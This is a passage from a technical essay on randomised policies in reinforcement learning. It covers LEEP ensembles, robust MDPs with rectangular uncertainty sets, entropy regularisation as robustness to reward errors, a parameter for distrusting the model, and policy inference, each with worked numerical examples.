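1. Resample the training levels with replacement to make four training sets, which stand in for four draws from the posterior.
2. Combine the four policies, one for each set, by giving each action the highest probability that any of them gives it and rescaling the results to sum to 1.
3. Train each policy on its own set, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the combined policy, and update the combination as training proceeds.

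The combined policy is nearly deterministic where the four policies agree and random where they disagree. For example, if three of them always go left and one always goes right, the combined policy goes left half the time. The square-root rule would go left 63% of the time, and a plain average 75%.

LEEP and PPO with an entropy bonus were each trained on 200 levels in each of four video games, with five runs per game. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO in three games and equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty scored higher than PPO but lower than LEEP, and a version that averaged the policies also scored lower than LEEP. The researchers chose games in which earlier work had found large gaps between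 training and test scores, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

### Preparing for the worst model

To guarantee a return, a planner may optimize for the worst plausible model instead of averaging over a posterior. A robust MDP replaces the posterior with an uncertainty set of possible transition probabilities. The planner picks the policy with the highest return when an imaginary adversary, who knows the policy, picks the worst member of the set. The step in the argument that averages over deterministic policies then fails, because the adversary can choose a different model for each deterministic policy but must choose a single model against a random policy.

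Whether this makes randomness worthwhile depends on the shape of the set. Treat each of the robot's trips as a single decision, with estimated success rates of 0.75 and 0.5. Suppose the planner fears that these rates are too high. It might allow an error of up to 0.4 in each corridor, or it might allow errors that add up to at most 0.4 across both. The guaranteed success rates (worked out for this invented example) are:

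| Policy | Up to 0.4 in each corridor | At most 0.4 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Even split | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| Always right | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A coin toss gives the robot no protection when the adversary can fully spoil both corridors, so the robot should take the corridor with the better worst case. If the adversary has to divide a limited error between the corridors, a coin toss helps because the adversary can't know which one to spoil, and the robot does best by choosing each corridor half the time. If the designer instead limited the square root of the sum of the squared errors to 0.4, the best policy would go left 75% of the time.

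With either kind of joint limit, always going left becomes the best policy once the limit drops to 0.25, the gap between the estimates. A designer who tightens the limit as data accumulate will therefore get a policy that is random at first and deterministic later. The shrinking uncertainty set produces this change without a separate penalty on information.

A set is (s, a)-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, and s-rectangular if it chooses separately for each state but jointly for the actions there. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui with showing in 2005 that deterministic policies suffice in the (s, a)-rectangular case. In that case, each action has a worst-case value that does not depend on how often the agent takes it. A random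 policy only averages these values, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest one.

In the s-rectangular case, an optimal policy may have to be random, a result that *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, two actions, a discount factor of ½ and one unknown transition probability. Either deterministic policy has a worst-case return of zero, but taking one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.732, guarantees a return of 0.845. Some s-rectangular problems still have deterministic solutions, and *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes several conditions that ensure this, including one for uncertainty sets built from observations of an existing policy.

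Even an agent with memory sometimes needs to randomize to get the best guarantee. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1, the other to a state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and guarantees an expected return of 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see where it ends up and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29.

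If that agent made its first choice without a coin, it would guarantee only 3.84, because the adversary could choose the model that makes the choice wrong. The coin raises the guarantee by making the first outcome equally good under both models. But if the agent believed both models equally likely and wanted the best average, it would expect 4.29 with or without the coin.

This advantage of memory also depends on the uncertainty set. If the adversary may choose any probability between the two extremes, it can make both actions lead to the rewarding state half the time. Every policy then earns 2.37, because there is nothing to learn. For uncertainty sets with no special structure, even evaluating one policy's worst case is NP-hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that for such sets, every optimal policy may need both memory and randomness.

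### Insurance against wrong rewards

Robust planning also gives a new reading of the information penalty itself. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions. The same steps work for any reference policy ρ and inverse temperature β. For every policy π,

−(1/β) KL(π, ρ) = min over q of Σ π(a) [−(1/β) log(q(a)/ρ(a))],

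where q ranges over all distributions on the actions. To see why, note that the sum on the right equals −(1/β) KL(π, ρ) + (1/β) KL(π, q), and the last term is smallest, at zero, when q equals π. Free energy is therefore the agent's expected value after an adversary has picked q and added −(1/β) log(q(a)/ρ(a)) to the value of each action.

The softmax policy thus guarantees the robot 0.803 against this adversary, and always going left guarantees it 0.758. These are the free energies computed earlier for the robot's single decision at β = 7. If the robot always goes left, the adversary's best reply is to lower the value of left by (log 2)/7, or 0.099.

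When the reference is an even split, this figure is also the most that any action's value can fall. The changes must average at least zero across the two corridors, so a fall on one side requires a rise on the other. If left loses 0.05, right has to gain at least 0.078. The insurance therefore covers errors that favour one action over another, up to a size that β sets. It does not cover the robot's actual error, because always going left in the real building is worth 0.75 instead of 0.857, and that fall of 0.107 is just outside the set. With β fixed, collecting more data does not shrink the set.

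A larger gap in the cover concerns transitions. Eysenbach and Levine state that their problem perturbs the rewards and leaves the dynamics unchanged. A wrong reward changes how much the agent earns on a route, but not where the route leads. A wrong transition probability can take the agent to states it never planned for. For a fixed policy, the planner could convert the error into an equivalent change in an action's value, namely

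γ Σ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′),

where P is the learned model, P′ is the true one and V is the value of the next state under P′. The size of this change depends on how good or bad the next states are. If the model overlooks a 1% chance of falling down the stairs, and a fall costs 1,000 more than a safe step, the action's value is too high by 10γ. At β = 7 with two actions, the penalty covers a fall of only 0.099. A designer could lower β enough to cover the stairs, but the agent would then act almost at random everywhere else.

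### A separate parameter for distrust

So far the agent has either trusted its posterior completely or replaced it with a set. But the posterior may come from a poor prior or a wrong assumption about the data. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, add a parameter for how far the agent distrusts the posterior. They write α for the policy's inverse temperature and β for the new parameter. The equations below use β for the inverse temperature and ν for the new parameter.

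Let μ(θ | s, a) be the agent's belief about the transition probabilities θ for an action. In one model, the action is worth

Q_θ(s, a) = Σ θ(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γF(s′)],

where F(s′) is the value of the next state, net of later penalties. The agent then combines the models and the actions:

U(s, a) = (1/ν) log E_μ[exp(νQ_θ(s, a))],

F(s) = (1/β) log Σ ρ(a | s) exp(βU(s, a)).

The first formula comes from a KL penalty for moving the belief away from μ. The belief shifts towards models in which the action turns out badly when ν is negative, and towards favourable models when ν is positive. The second formula is the soft value of a state with U in place of Q, so the policy is proportional to ρ(a | s) exp(βU(s, a)). Substituting the formula for U into the one for F gives a single recursion, and the paper proves that it has one solution, which repeated updating finds.

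Familiar planners appear at the limits:

| β | ν | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Follows the reference policy |
| Infinity | 0 | Greedy, trusts the posterior |
| Infinity | Minus infinity | Greedy, assumes the worst model in the belief |
| Infinity | Plus infinity | Greedy, assumes the best model in the belief |

The planner that relies on its posterior still falls short of the ideal agent in the opening argument. The recursion draws a new model at every step, so the agent in effect plans with the average transition probabilities. It does not plan to learn from what happens, whereas an agent in an epistemic POMDP can, because one model holds for the whole episode.

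U gives an uncertain action the same value as K-learning does at temperature 1/ν. For a normal belief with variance σ², it adds νσ²/2 to the mean, which is a bonus when ν is positive and a penalty when ν is negative. In the earlier example, one action averaged a reward of 0.5 over 1,000 trials and another averaged 0.4. At β = 10 and ν = 0, the agent picks the second action 27% of the time. If the second average comes from only four trials, this falls to 10% at ν = −4 and rises to 56% at ν = 4. If it comes from 1,000 trials, the figure is 27% at all three values of ν. More data therefore shrinks the effect of ν but doesn't reduce the randomness from β, which leaves the policy as random after 1,000 trials as it would be if the model were known.

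Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate the two parameters in a gridworld with a goal worth 1, holes that cost 1, and chance tiles that push the agent onto a neighbouring tile with unknown probabilities. The agent's belief about these probabilities was uniform. The planned routes differed as follows:

| | ν = −400 (pessimistic) | ν = 400 (optimistic) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 3 (more random) | Wide upper corridor | Wide lower corridor, relying on chance tiles |
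| β = 11 (less random) | Narrow upper corridor, no chance tiles | Narrow lower corridor, across two chance tiles |

The more random agent kept to wide corridors because a random step in a narrow one could land it in a hole. Pessimism about the model only changed which wide corridor it took. In this example, randomness did not make the agent cautious about the unknown tiles, since it avoided them only when ν was negative, however random its policy was.

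In a further experiment, the agent updated its belief and replanned after each of 300 steps. Lower β produced more exploration but could reduce long-term reward, because the policy stayed random even after the agent had learned the tiles. Higher ν also encouraged exploration, and its effect faded as the agent gathered data, although strong optimism could make the agent persist with a bad plan. The experiment used only positive values of ν, so it did not test whether pessimism protects an agent while it learns.

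Fox and Tishby's claim connects limits on the policy's information with model uncertainty, but Grau-Moya and colleagues treat the two separately. They even list Rubin, Shamir and Tishby's chapter, on which the claim rests, among studies that limit the policy's information without considering model uncertainty. This overlooks the chapter's stated claim of robustness, but it is accurate about the chapter's recursion, which contains no belief over models.

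### A distribution over plans

In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) derives the randomness of actions from a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The probability of each policy π is proportional to exp(J(π)), where J(π) is its expected return. The probability of an action in a state is the total probability of the policies that prescribe it.

For a single decision, this is ordinary softmax with β = 1. It differs from maximising reward plus entropy when the agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's example, one action earns 1 and ends the task. The other earns nothing and has an even chance of ending the task or returning the agent to the same choice. The distribution over policies gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73, while maximising reward plus entropy gives it 0.55. The probabilities differ because a drawn policy fixes one action for every visit,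 whereas an agent maximising reward plus entropy chooses again each time.

Two effects account for the gap. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for departing from an even split would give a probability of 0.65 (a calculation not in the paper). The drop from 0.73 to 0.65 comes from the chance to choose again, which makes the wrong action less harmful. The rest of the gap comes from the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for staying longer.

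Tolpin calls the distribution a posterior and describes its spread as epistemic uncertainty about the best behaviour. But he assumes a fixed model of the environment, and the formula includes no observations of it. He interprets the spread as uncertainty about preferences, where a small difference in return means a weak preference between two policies. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the distribution more concentrated, though the agent has learned nothing. In the robot's learned model, always going left is worth 0.857 and always going right 0.667, so the distribution gives left a probability of 0.55, regardless of how many trials the model was learned from. To represent model uncertainty, the distribution would have to depend on the data, as the posterior in Thompson sampling does.

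The experiments compared an approximation of this method with soft actor-critic over 25 training runs per task. In blackjack, where the rules are known and the best policy is deterministic, both methods did better with less randomness. Tolpin's method lost an average of 0.19 per game with the original rewards and 0.12 with rewards 100 times as large. Soft actor-critic lost 0.32 with an entropy weight of 1 and 0.08 with a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the best possible policy.

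In Triangle Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tyre on its way to a goal, the pattern reversed. On the first of four reported instances, dividing the rewards by five, which makes the policy more random, raised the success rate of Tolpin's method from 47% to 57%. Lowering the entropy weight reduced soft actor-critic's success rate from 58% to 50%. The simulator was exact, so uncertainty about the model cannot explain why randomness helped. It more likely helped the search for a policy during training. Tolpin reports that the original rewards made the distribution sharply peaked, with low average returns that varied widely between runs.
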